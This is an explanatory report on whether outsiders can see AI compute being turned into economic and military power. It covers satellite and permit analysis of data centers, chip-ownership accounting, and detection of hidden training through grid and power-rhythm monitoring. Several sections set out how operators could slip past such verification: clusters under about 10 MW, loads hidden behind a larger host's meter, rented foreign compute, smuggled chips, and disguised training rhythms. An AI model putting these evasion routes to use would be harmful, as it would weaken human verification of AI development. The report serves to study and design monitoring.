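# How visible is the conversion of an AI lead into economic and military power?

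## What is an AI lead, and what makes its uses visible?

An AI lead is a state's or company's advantage over rivals in the capability of its AI systems or in its ability to run them at scale. The definition includes scale because an excellent model on a few thousand chips may do less for its owner than a good model on a few million. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many AI chips it has to run them.

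Evaluators usually express an AI lead in months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. People disagree about what such a number means. In September the China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology*, Associated Press). Two months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described a gap of up to nine months as a serious threat to China. The two numbers are close, and whether eight or nine months is a lot depends on what the leader can do in that time.

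Having the best AI gives a state no extra ships and a company no extra revenue until someone puts the AI to work, and organizations can be slow to do this. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, that the military effect of AI depends mostly on assimilation: a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. This is one author's guess, but if it is right, a follower eight months behind would match the leader's present AI long before the leader gained that ability, unless the lead grew in the meantime. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, raises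 the possibility that a small initial lead compounds into a much larger one.

A conversion channel is a way of turning an AI lead into economic or military power. Each channel leaves different signatures, meaning traces that an outsider can measure, such as heat, a purchase record or a test launch.

| Conversion channel | What the leader does | Typical signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Builds data centers and fills them with chips, to run more AI | Electricity demand, chip orders, construction sites |
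| Factories | Designs and automates new plants | Construction, orders for machine tools, freight |
| Weapons | Develops and fields new arms | Test launches, deployments |
| Civilian industry | Expands ordinary production that could later switch to military goods | Output, hiring, trade figures |
| Trading | Bets on markets with better forecasts | Price movements, unusual profits |
| Research | Makes discoveries faster than rivals | Patents, publications, changes in hiring |
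| Purely cognitive work | Plans, persuades and spies | Leaks, and effects on other people |

The rows overlap because weapons need factories and nearly everything in the table needs computing. A single project may therefore leave several kinds of trace.

### Seeing a building and knowing what it is for

A trace may let an observer only detect an activity, or also identify and attribute it. Detection means noticing that something unusual is happening, identification means establishing what the activity is for, and attribution means establishing who is behind it and, for an AI lead, whether AI made it possible. An observer can detect an activity but be unable to identify it for months, as happened to US intelligence with a building in the Syrian desert.

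According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the United States had indications in 2005 that Syrians and North Koreans were working on a project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. The building was easy to see once they knew roughly where to look, but its purpose was hard to determine. The images showed no heavy electrical supply, massive ventilation or visible cooling system, and Syria had disguised the building's outline with thin outer walls and a light roof. A US diplomatic cable that Scoop (2008) published describes al-Kibar, as of fall 2006, as an "enigmatic site".

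Dozens of handheld photographs, some taken inside the building, allowed the Americans to identify it as a reactor in spring 2007. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite pictures. The interior shots showed the vertical tubes of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, which helped link it to North Korea, the only country that had built that type in the previous 35 years. Syria never conceded that the building was a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, President Assad called it "a military site under construction".

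Attribution is likely to be harder when the suspected ingredient is AI. The reactor's design narrowed the list of possible helpers to one, but a missile designed with AI may look just like one designed without it. Even for data centers, where the presence of AI is not in doubt, a perfect analysis of a site sometimes can't identify its users because the contracts are secret, according to *Methodology* by the research organization Epoch AI.

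The case also illustrates two measures of time. The detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and its discovery. Syria probably began construction in 2001, so the lag was about five years until the "enigmatic site" was found and about six until it was identified as a reactor. The warning time is the time from discovery until the new capability can be used. Officials judged that the reactor could have started at any time after Syria finished its water supply in early August 2007, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Counting from spring 2007, the warning time was therefore a few months for the reactor, and it would have been longer for a usable bomb. Israel bombed the building on September 6. Pruet and colleagues regard time to respond as stabilizing in itself, because a state that believes it has time is under less pressure to attack first.

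### Who is watching

The US government officially disclosed Syria's al-Kibar reactor on April 24, 2008, some seven years after construction began and a year after its analysts had identified it. The New York Times had reported in October 2007, about half a year after that identification, that Israel had bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. US officials confirmed nothing publicly at the time because they feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. Israel had brought conclusive intelligence to Washington, so it knew at least as early as the Americans did. Dating the discovery by the official disclosure would therefore give a lag of seven years, when the best-informed state took about six at most.

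In general, a public detection lag gives an upper limit on how long states took to find a project, but it is little help in estimating how much sooner they found it. Lags can also be measured only for projects that eventually became public, so published cases are a poor guide to how long the best-hidden projects go undetected.

Intelligence services have the widest range of sources: their own satellites, intercepted communications, spies and defectors. But a good deal of monitoring now happens outside government. Epoch AI maps AI data centers using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It also uses news reports. It first heard of a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, then found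 the buildings by comparing satellite images with an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

Investors and traders watch to make money. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite heat images that show investors when a data center has started up. A trader who learns something this way has a reason to trade on it before telling anyone, so traders, like governments, may know things well before the public does.

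### What makes a signature strong

Size is the obvious factor in how visible a data center is. Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center for OpenAI, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A site that large can't be hidden from satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how data centers become harder to recognize as they shrink, measuring size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on a building that small. At 1,000, it can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels. At 100, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and an observer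 overhead can't recognize it.

A project that must buy from outsiders leaves records with the sellers, and the fewer the sellers, the easier the records are to watch. Advanced chips are an extreme case. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors. Customs data can show the movement of other key components, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists this among the ways to find undeclared data centers. A project that relies on stockpiles or domestic suppliers leaves much less evidence for outsiders to examine.

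People make a secret project visible because they talk, change jobs and get noticed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that the people inside such a project are the part most likely to leak its secrets, and cites the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. Contractors and neighbors can notice the work too. An AI lead could reduce this source of visibility in particular. If AI systems do work that once took thousands of engineers and clerks, fewer people will know enough to reveal it.

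The last factor is how much ordinary activity looks like the project. A steady load of 10 megawatts is large, but smelters, paper mills, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, so the load alone does not show that AI is behind it. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from lookalikes by requiring a combination of features. Warehouses and factories may resemble data centers, but few have all three of external cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation.

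### Why one test is rarely enough

How much lookalikes matter depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing searched for is among everything examined. When the base rate is very low, most of the alarms are false, even with a good test. The following example is invented.

A hypothetical country has 300,000 large buildings, three of which contain hidden projects. A test catches 90 percent of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. If every building is tested, the test flags an average of 2.7 real sites and about 3,000 other buildings. An inspector who visits a flagged building has less than one chance in a thousand of finding a project.

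Now the analysts put the flagged buildings through a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first. It clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. About 30 innocent buildings remain, with 2.4 real sites among them, and the inspector's chance rises to roughly one in 13. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after a positive test = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.01)

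Each positive result makes the odds that a site is a hidden project 90 times higher. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to 1 to 1,100 after one positive test and 1 to 12 after two. A third independent positive would raise them to about 7 to 1 in favor. But each test also misses a tenth of the real sites that reach it, so two tests together miss 19 percent of all real sites.

This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. Suppose the first test reads electricity meters and the second uses a heat camera. Nearly all the electricity a building uses ends up as heat, so a large bakery that sets off a false alarm on the first test will probably set one off on the second. If 30 percent of the first test's false alarms also trigger the second, 900 buildings remain wrongly flagged instead of 30. A test based on different evidence, such as chip purchases or a former employee's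 account, is far more useful than another measurement of the same power.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kilowatts on average, about the load of a hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips. Screening by average load alone would leave nearly a million buildings to investigate. The shape of the load narrows the search, because chips run through the night and so have a flat load, while most businesses do not. Of 796 metered buildings averaging above 50 kilowatts, only six (0.8 percent) had similarly flat loads, close to the invented false-alarm rate above. But the 796 were a convenience sample, and in a model of the national building stock the figure was about 7.5 buildings out of 492,000. In a stock of that size, the sample's rate would give some 3,700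 false alarms and the model's rate fewer than ten, few enough buildings for inspectors to visit in a week.

How much an analyst can learn from a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden project if one existed. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country is hiding a project. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting it, finding nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to about 9 percent. If the search had only a 10 percent chance of detecting it, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

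Many real searches are of the weaker kind. The US National Academies found that stored nuclear weapons are hard to detect because instruments pick up their radiation only within about 100 meters, and the radiation is easy to shield. A satellite survey that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that a country has no secret stockpile. Timing also matters. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites would probably be good at tracking the construction of a data center on the seabed, but finding one already in place would be much harder. If satellite images covered the years when a site would have been built and showed no construction, they would be real evidence that no site exists, while a survey that began afterwards would prove little.

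## Can large data centers and their chips be hidden?

Somebody has usually announced a large AI data center, reported on it or applied for a permit, so analysts rarely have to search a whole country for one. They start from a short list of likely sites, which avoids most of the false alarms they would get from testing every large building. Epoch AI also uses other databases and social media posts, and sometimes finds sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, its researchers found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's directory had 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

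### From a permit to a number of chips

Once the analysts have an address, they look for permits and buy satellite images. Air-quality permits are especially useful, because data centers normally have diesel backup generators and the permit gives their number and size. Applications for gas turbines can include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, with pixels ten meters across, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Analysts need pixels of about 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

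Analysts look most closely at the cooling equipment because it has to be large enough to remove the chips' heat, so its size in a picture can be used to estimate the data center's power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. At Google's data center in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a calculation from the water flow in a permit document gives almost the same figure.

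Two formulas lead from cooling to power. Epoch AI calls the power available to the computing equipment "IT power":

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × overhead ratio

The cooling overhead, which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, is typically a ratio of about 1.3, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Dividing IT power by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the H100-equivalents. Nobody can see the type of chip from above, so unless a company has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that a site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

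Stargate Abilene is a Texas site where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 31, 2024. Eight buildings went up, with rows of chillers that have 24 fans each. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the power one building needs, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some estimates came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, so the ratio of total power to IT power is about 1.4. That is on the high side, as expected for an air-cooled site. Epoch AI estimated that the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which works out to roughly 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Each chip counts as about two and a half H100s.

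| | One building | Eight buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Chips, if all buildings match the first | about 50,000 | about 400,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 127,000 | 1,019,000 |

There is firm evidence for only six of the eight buildings. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six, with a combined 618 megawatts. Epoch AI inferred the status of the other two, which account for a quarter of the site's million H100-equivalents, from how far along a building looked. Building 8 looked about as far along in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 had started up about seven months after that, so Building 8 should have been ready around November 1.

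A finished building can also stand idle for a while. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. A month later, Oracle still put the operating capacity at 200 megawatts, about the capacity of two buildings. Satellite images gave clearer signs of activity at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats colored smears on the cooling fans as a sign of operation. The smears appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves in between. An image from another date shows water vapor over some of the cooling towers.

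Based on the specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had reference values, its estimates came to between 77 and 118 percent of them. But it had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so the model may be less accurate on new sites. Estimates can also be wrong because the equipment is misidentified. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They caught the mistake because it was so large, and they might have missed a smaller one.

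Even so, images of a site are often more reliable than its owner's statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares press releases about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. In Memphis, permits for xAI's Colossus site covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

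A very large site is also visible long before it is finished. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked in 2025 took, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. At Stargate New Mexico, crews began clearing land in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects completion at the end of 2028, which would give a rival watching the site about three years' notice.

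### The 10-megawatt limit

Satellites reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer published a classifier for data centers in 2025. It recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample apparently included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

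Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near there, because large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers make a compact data center stand out.

The Federation of American Scientists warns in a study that even the largest data centers may look too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing their locations. This is compatible with Clymer's perfect hit rate, which means that the classifier recognized the large data centers it was given. An analyst scanning a whole country must also deal with all the warehouses the classifier wrongly flags.

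The usual method already fails on one common design. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips use more power in the same space. Amazon isn't trying to hide its data centers, and an owner who was could presumably hide them better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

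The computing capacity that fits under a limit in megawatts also grows each year. Ten megawatts of IT power runs about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, and about 12,000 at Abilene. Epoch AI projects that it will run about 29,000 at Stargate New Mexico. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites has therefore doubled roughly every two years. If that continues, a site just small enough to escape notice in 2030 could hold about four times as much computing capacity as one built in 2026.

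### Who is using the chips

Images do not show what the chips are used for or who uses them. Outsiders know that OpenAI uses Abilene because the companies have said so. When companies disclose less, outsiders may have to guess even who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with 221 megawatts of IT power, more than Horinger has, and lists its chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

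Knowing who owns the chips would not reveal who uses them or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Large companies such as Google and Amazon use their own chips to serve cloud customers, develop models and run products such as advertising systems, and Epoch AI can't say which of these uses takes the most computing. In September 2026, Epoch AI began to estimate how much computing five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Those estimates cover whole companies, so a rival could not use them to learn what one building in Texas was doing on a given day.

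If analysts cannot tell how much of a company's computing power goes to advertising and how much to model training, they are unlikely to spot a weapons project inside one data center. A government that wanted secret computing power would therefore find it easier to take over part of a known data center than to build a secret one. It would not have to clear land or install chillers. A change in power draw would not stand out either, since Epoch AI estimates that data centers' average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

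### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also track chips from the few companies able to make them. The packaging that joins processors to their memory is another bottleneck, and TSMC dominates that too. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Anyone who wants a large hidden cluster must therefore get the chips from known factories.

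China's separate supply chain changes this less than one might expect. Huawei makes its own AI chips but is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Nobody publishes a full list of who bought which chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and the high end of most of its 90 percent intervals is about twice the low end. To divide the total among owners, Epoch AI relies on statements such as Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

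In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used these data to ask how much computing could be missing. Of 20.2 million AI chips, they counted 15.7 million with a known owner. The other 4.5 million were 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They call the units chips, but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives for the world at the end of 2025, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

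They also reported that analysts had located facilities housing 15 percent of the total. That figure was out of date, as it came from November 2025, when Epoch AI's directory held only 13 sites, all in the United States, with 2.5 million of about 15 million H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI added sites, many of them abroad, the share rose to 44 percent by September 2026 and 46 percent by December. Most of the computing that had not been located in 2025 could probably have been found if someone had looked for it.

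Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million would be about the size of Stargate Abilene, and Epoch AI lists only one larger site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.475 million. No one could put that much in one place without it showing up in satellite images. An owner who split it into sites of 10,000 would need a hundred sites, each with its own staff, power connection and chance of discovery. The largest cluster hidden from the public is therefore probably far below a million.

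The bound is also weaker because it covers only chips without a known owner. Microsoft's chips count as traced even if they sit in an unlisted data center, and they would still count if a government had asked for a few thousand of them to be kept out of public view. More than half of the world's AI computing still has no address in Epoch AI's directory, although most of it has a known owner. The records behind the ownership figures don't show where it is. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can take weeks or months more to reach a data center. A company can also put them in any country where it is allowed to build.

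The million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten treated as possibly hidden are only 5 percent of the total, which is well within the error of such estimates. An earlier error by Epoch AI was about as large. Its *Changelog* (2026) reports that researchers discovered in April that they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had added about a million H100-equivalents that did not exist.

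### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling can make ownership records wrong after the sale. If a firm in a third country lawfully buys 5,000 H100s and then ships them illegally to China, the world total is still correct, but the records show the wrong owner and country. Epoch AI left such chips out of its figures until April 30, 2026, when it added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled to mainland China. Smuggled chips still need power and cooling, but 5,000 H100s draw only about 5 megawatts, which is in the range Clymer's evidence doesn't cover, and the buyer could split them among several buildings.

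A company can rent computing abroad without moving any chips. If a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia, the construction site, the electricity demand and the chip imports all appear in Malaysia. Such a site may be easy to see. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, for example, with 473 megawatts of IT power, ranked fifth in the world on Epoch AI's list in late November. But an analyst who counts data centers by country will credit the computing to the host country, and only the rental contracts would show who benefits.

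The US government has begun to regulate these rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that since November 19, 2026, licenses have been required for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Applicants will presumably have to identify their customers, which satellite images cannot do. The public may never see the applications, and a customer who rents through a front company might not appear in them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rentals entirely. If they are right, a survey of data centers inside China would miss much of the computing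 power used by one of the country's leading AI developers.

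## Does electricity use reveal small or disguised computing sites?

A computing site that is too small to recognize in satellite images still uses electricity, and at about the same rate day and night, because an owner who switches the chips off for half the day needs twice as many to do the same work. Parshall asks how well a government could find such sites by looking for this steady load in electricity grid records.

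The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips, because a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not require owners to register clusters smaller than about that. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, but in practice it draws about 80 percent of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Sixteen chips therefore draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds about 60 percent, for a total of 26 kilowatts. The average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site draws as much as about 20 homes, and Parshall concludes that it could not run unnoticed on a household meter. That leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters to which it could be connected.

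Sixteen chips alone are of little use for training a large model. The worry is distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of a model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. A hundred small sites could then do much of the work of one large data center.

### Average load and load factor

Average load is the first way to narrow the search, and the load factor is the second:

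load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A shop that averages 30 kilowatts and peaks at 60 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. A site full of chips in constant use has a load factor close to 1.

Parshall counts a load as flat if its load factor is over 0.9 in a typical month. The United States has 943,000 commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of the larger ones pass this test, but neither estimate of the share is reliable. One comes from a metered sample, where 0.8 percent pass, but the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings. The other comes from a national model whose buildings have sharper peaks than real ones.

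Another limitation is that the load factors cover only buildings above 50 kilowatts, while a 16-chip site on its own meter averages 26. Perhaps 450,000 buildings fall between those two levels. If flat loads are as rare among them as in the metered sample, inspectors would have about 3,600 more buildings to check, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

The method depends on access to customers' meters. About 85 percent of American commercial meters can record use every 15 minutes or every hour, frequently enough to calculate a load factor. Parshall leaves aside whether a government may collect the data, but notes that American law protects businesses from searches less strictly than it protects homes.

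Watching the grid without the customers' meters works less well. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a neighborhood, and a 16-chip site adds about 1 percent to the peak load on one of its three wires. On a campus line at Caltech carrying about a megawatt, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, larger than the 26-kilowatt jump a hidden site causes when it starts up. The site's jump is easier to spot at night. But the United States has some 200,000 feeders, and a detector that raised one false alarm a day on each would produce six million false alarms a month.

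### Stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size for years, usually while looking for cannabis growing operations. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose electricity use averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what the 16-chip site draws. The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where growers stole electricity from the provincial utility, BC Hydro.

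BC Hydro estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and 850 by 2011. The 2011 figure is an average load of 97 megawatts, enough to run about 60,000 H100s with their cooling. Parshall estimates from police seizure files that the lamps at each site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts. That implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites at the peak, or fewer if fans and cooling used much of the power. BC Hydro recorded at most about 600 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010. A load as large as a big data center's, spread across many small sites, therefore persisted for years even though the utility knew roughly how much power it was losing.

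BC Hydro then installed smart meters and began to compare the power entering each part of the grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, a method called an energy balance. When the two differed by more than normal losses, field crews investigated. By December 2015 the utility had 9,116 measuring points for this comparison. It reported that theft fell by more than 80 percent, though an opposition critic disputed its figures. The smart meters and simpler analysis of their data probably account for most of the decline, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began connecting the grid devices to its theft-detection system only in October 2014.

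An energy balance compares the electricity a utility supplies with the electricity it bills for, so it finds only power that nobody pays for. It would miss a hidden AI developer who pays the bill, and the utility would have no commercial reason to look for one. Somebody would have to order a search of paying customers' meters for unusually constant use, and even that can fail if the chips share a meter with a larger business.

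### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

Parshall assumes that a site escapes notice if it accounts for less than a fifth of its host's average load. A 16-chip site then needs a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 places in the United States qualify. Since the meters can't narrow the list further, inspectors visit hosts at random. The number of visits they need is

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

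where N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of sites the training run needs, and g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. Suppose somebody wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in two years. That takes 131 sites of 16 chips. For a 95 percent chance of finding one, inspectors must visit about 5,300 hosts, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

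| Operations in the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year, if inspectors know the site size | Inspections a year, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. Each site also adds people who could reveal it, including the host, electricians, internet providers and technicians. Parshall expects 16 chips to need a technician's visit about once a year.

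These counts are optimistic because they assume that inspectors who enter the right building always find the chips, and that meter data expose every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. When Parshall tested a crude version of the meter check, which looked only for a lasting rise in monthly consumption, it missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites. If inspectors relied on that version and found the chips only half the time they entered the right building, the number of visits needed would roughly quadruple, to about 10,000 a year for a run of 10^26 operations and more than 90,000 for 10^25. The larger number is three times what OSHA manages. Random inspection would therefore work well for finding a few thousand hidden H100s but poorly for finding two hundred.

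### The longest run worth starting

A developer could also put all the chips in one place. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations within two years needs about 20,000 H100s, which draw 32 megawatts with cooling, as much as 26,000 homes. This assumes that the chips run constantly and use 8-bit arithmetic throughout; with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would need about twice as many. A load of 32 megawatts is well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide such a load under the one-fifth rule, and all of them are in heavily documented industries.

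The two-year limit matters, since a developer with unlimited time could manage with very few chips. It comes from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A developer with a deadline can start now or wait for better chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a short delay improves the chips in proportion to g but uses up part of the time left. The two effects balance when the remaining time is 1/g, so a run longer than that would lose to one that started later. Parshall uses a version with three growth rates:

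longest run = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Each is a natural logarithm, so growth of 50 percent a year counts as 0.41. Parshall assumes that under a treaty that slows AI research, the three would grow by 6, 50 and 3 percent a year. The logarithms then sum to 0.49, and the limit is 740 days. Today the three quantities multiply by 1.37, 3 and 3.5 each year, which gives a limit of four and a half months. Epoch AI leaves out spending, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run, and gets about nine months.

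A treaty that slows AI progress makes small, slow training runs worthwhile, and these are the hardest to find. Without a treaty, a hidden run would have to be much larger. To finish 10^27 operations in four and a half months, a developer would need more than 100,000 H100s and about 170 megawatts of power.

The limit on a training run's length is economic, not physical. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* reports that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues derived, but that the data do not support their account of how developers choose a run's length. A secret project with no competitor might reasonably accept a slow run, so two years is only a planning assumption.

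### Recognizing training by its rhythm

A building's average electricity use can reveal that it contains chips, but not what they are doing. Faster measurements can help distinguish training a model from answering users' requests. When many chips train a model together, they draw high power while computing and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about every second in large runs. Chips that answer users' requests don't share a cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

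In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find this rhythm with a meter on a facility's power supply. But the rhythm drifts, for example when chips overheat or network links clog. A test for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of simulated runs without drift but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from passive sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for a slowly changing frequency that stands out across all of them.

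The test used 200 simulated five-minute recordings with a dominant training run at each of several levels of drift, and 200 in which the chips mainly served users. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of recordings, the tracker found at least 96 percent of the training runs. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary commercial meter records every 15 minutes, which is far too slow, so an inspector would have to install a special meter.

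A 1 percent false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day at every monitored site. The researchers therefore combined each site's results over a full day, which let them reduce the rate to 0.1 percent per site. They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one seriously weakened the tracker, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. The full-day test still detected 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment with real training, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

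All the detection rates come from simulated power data. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of serving users themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Other repetitive work, such as processing documents in bulk, could also set off the tracker. The researchers also did not model energy storage large enough to flatten the load. Some data centers may install such storage to help the grid, and the inspector would then need a second meter between the storage and the chips.

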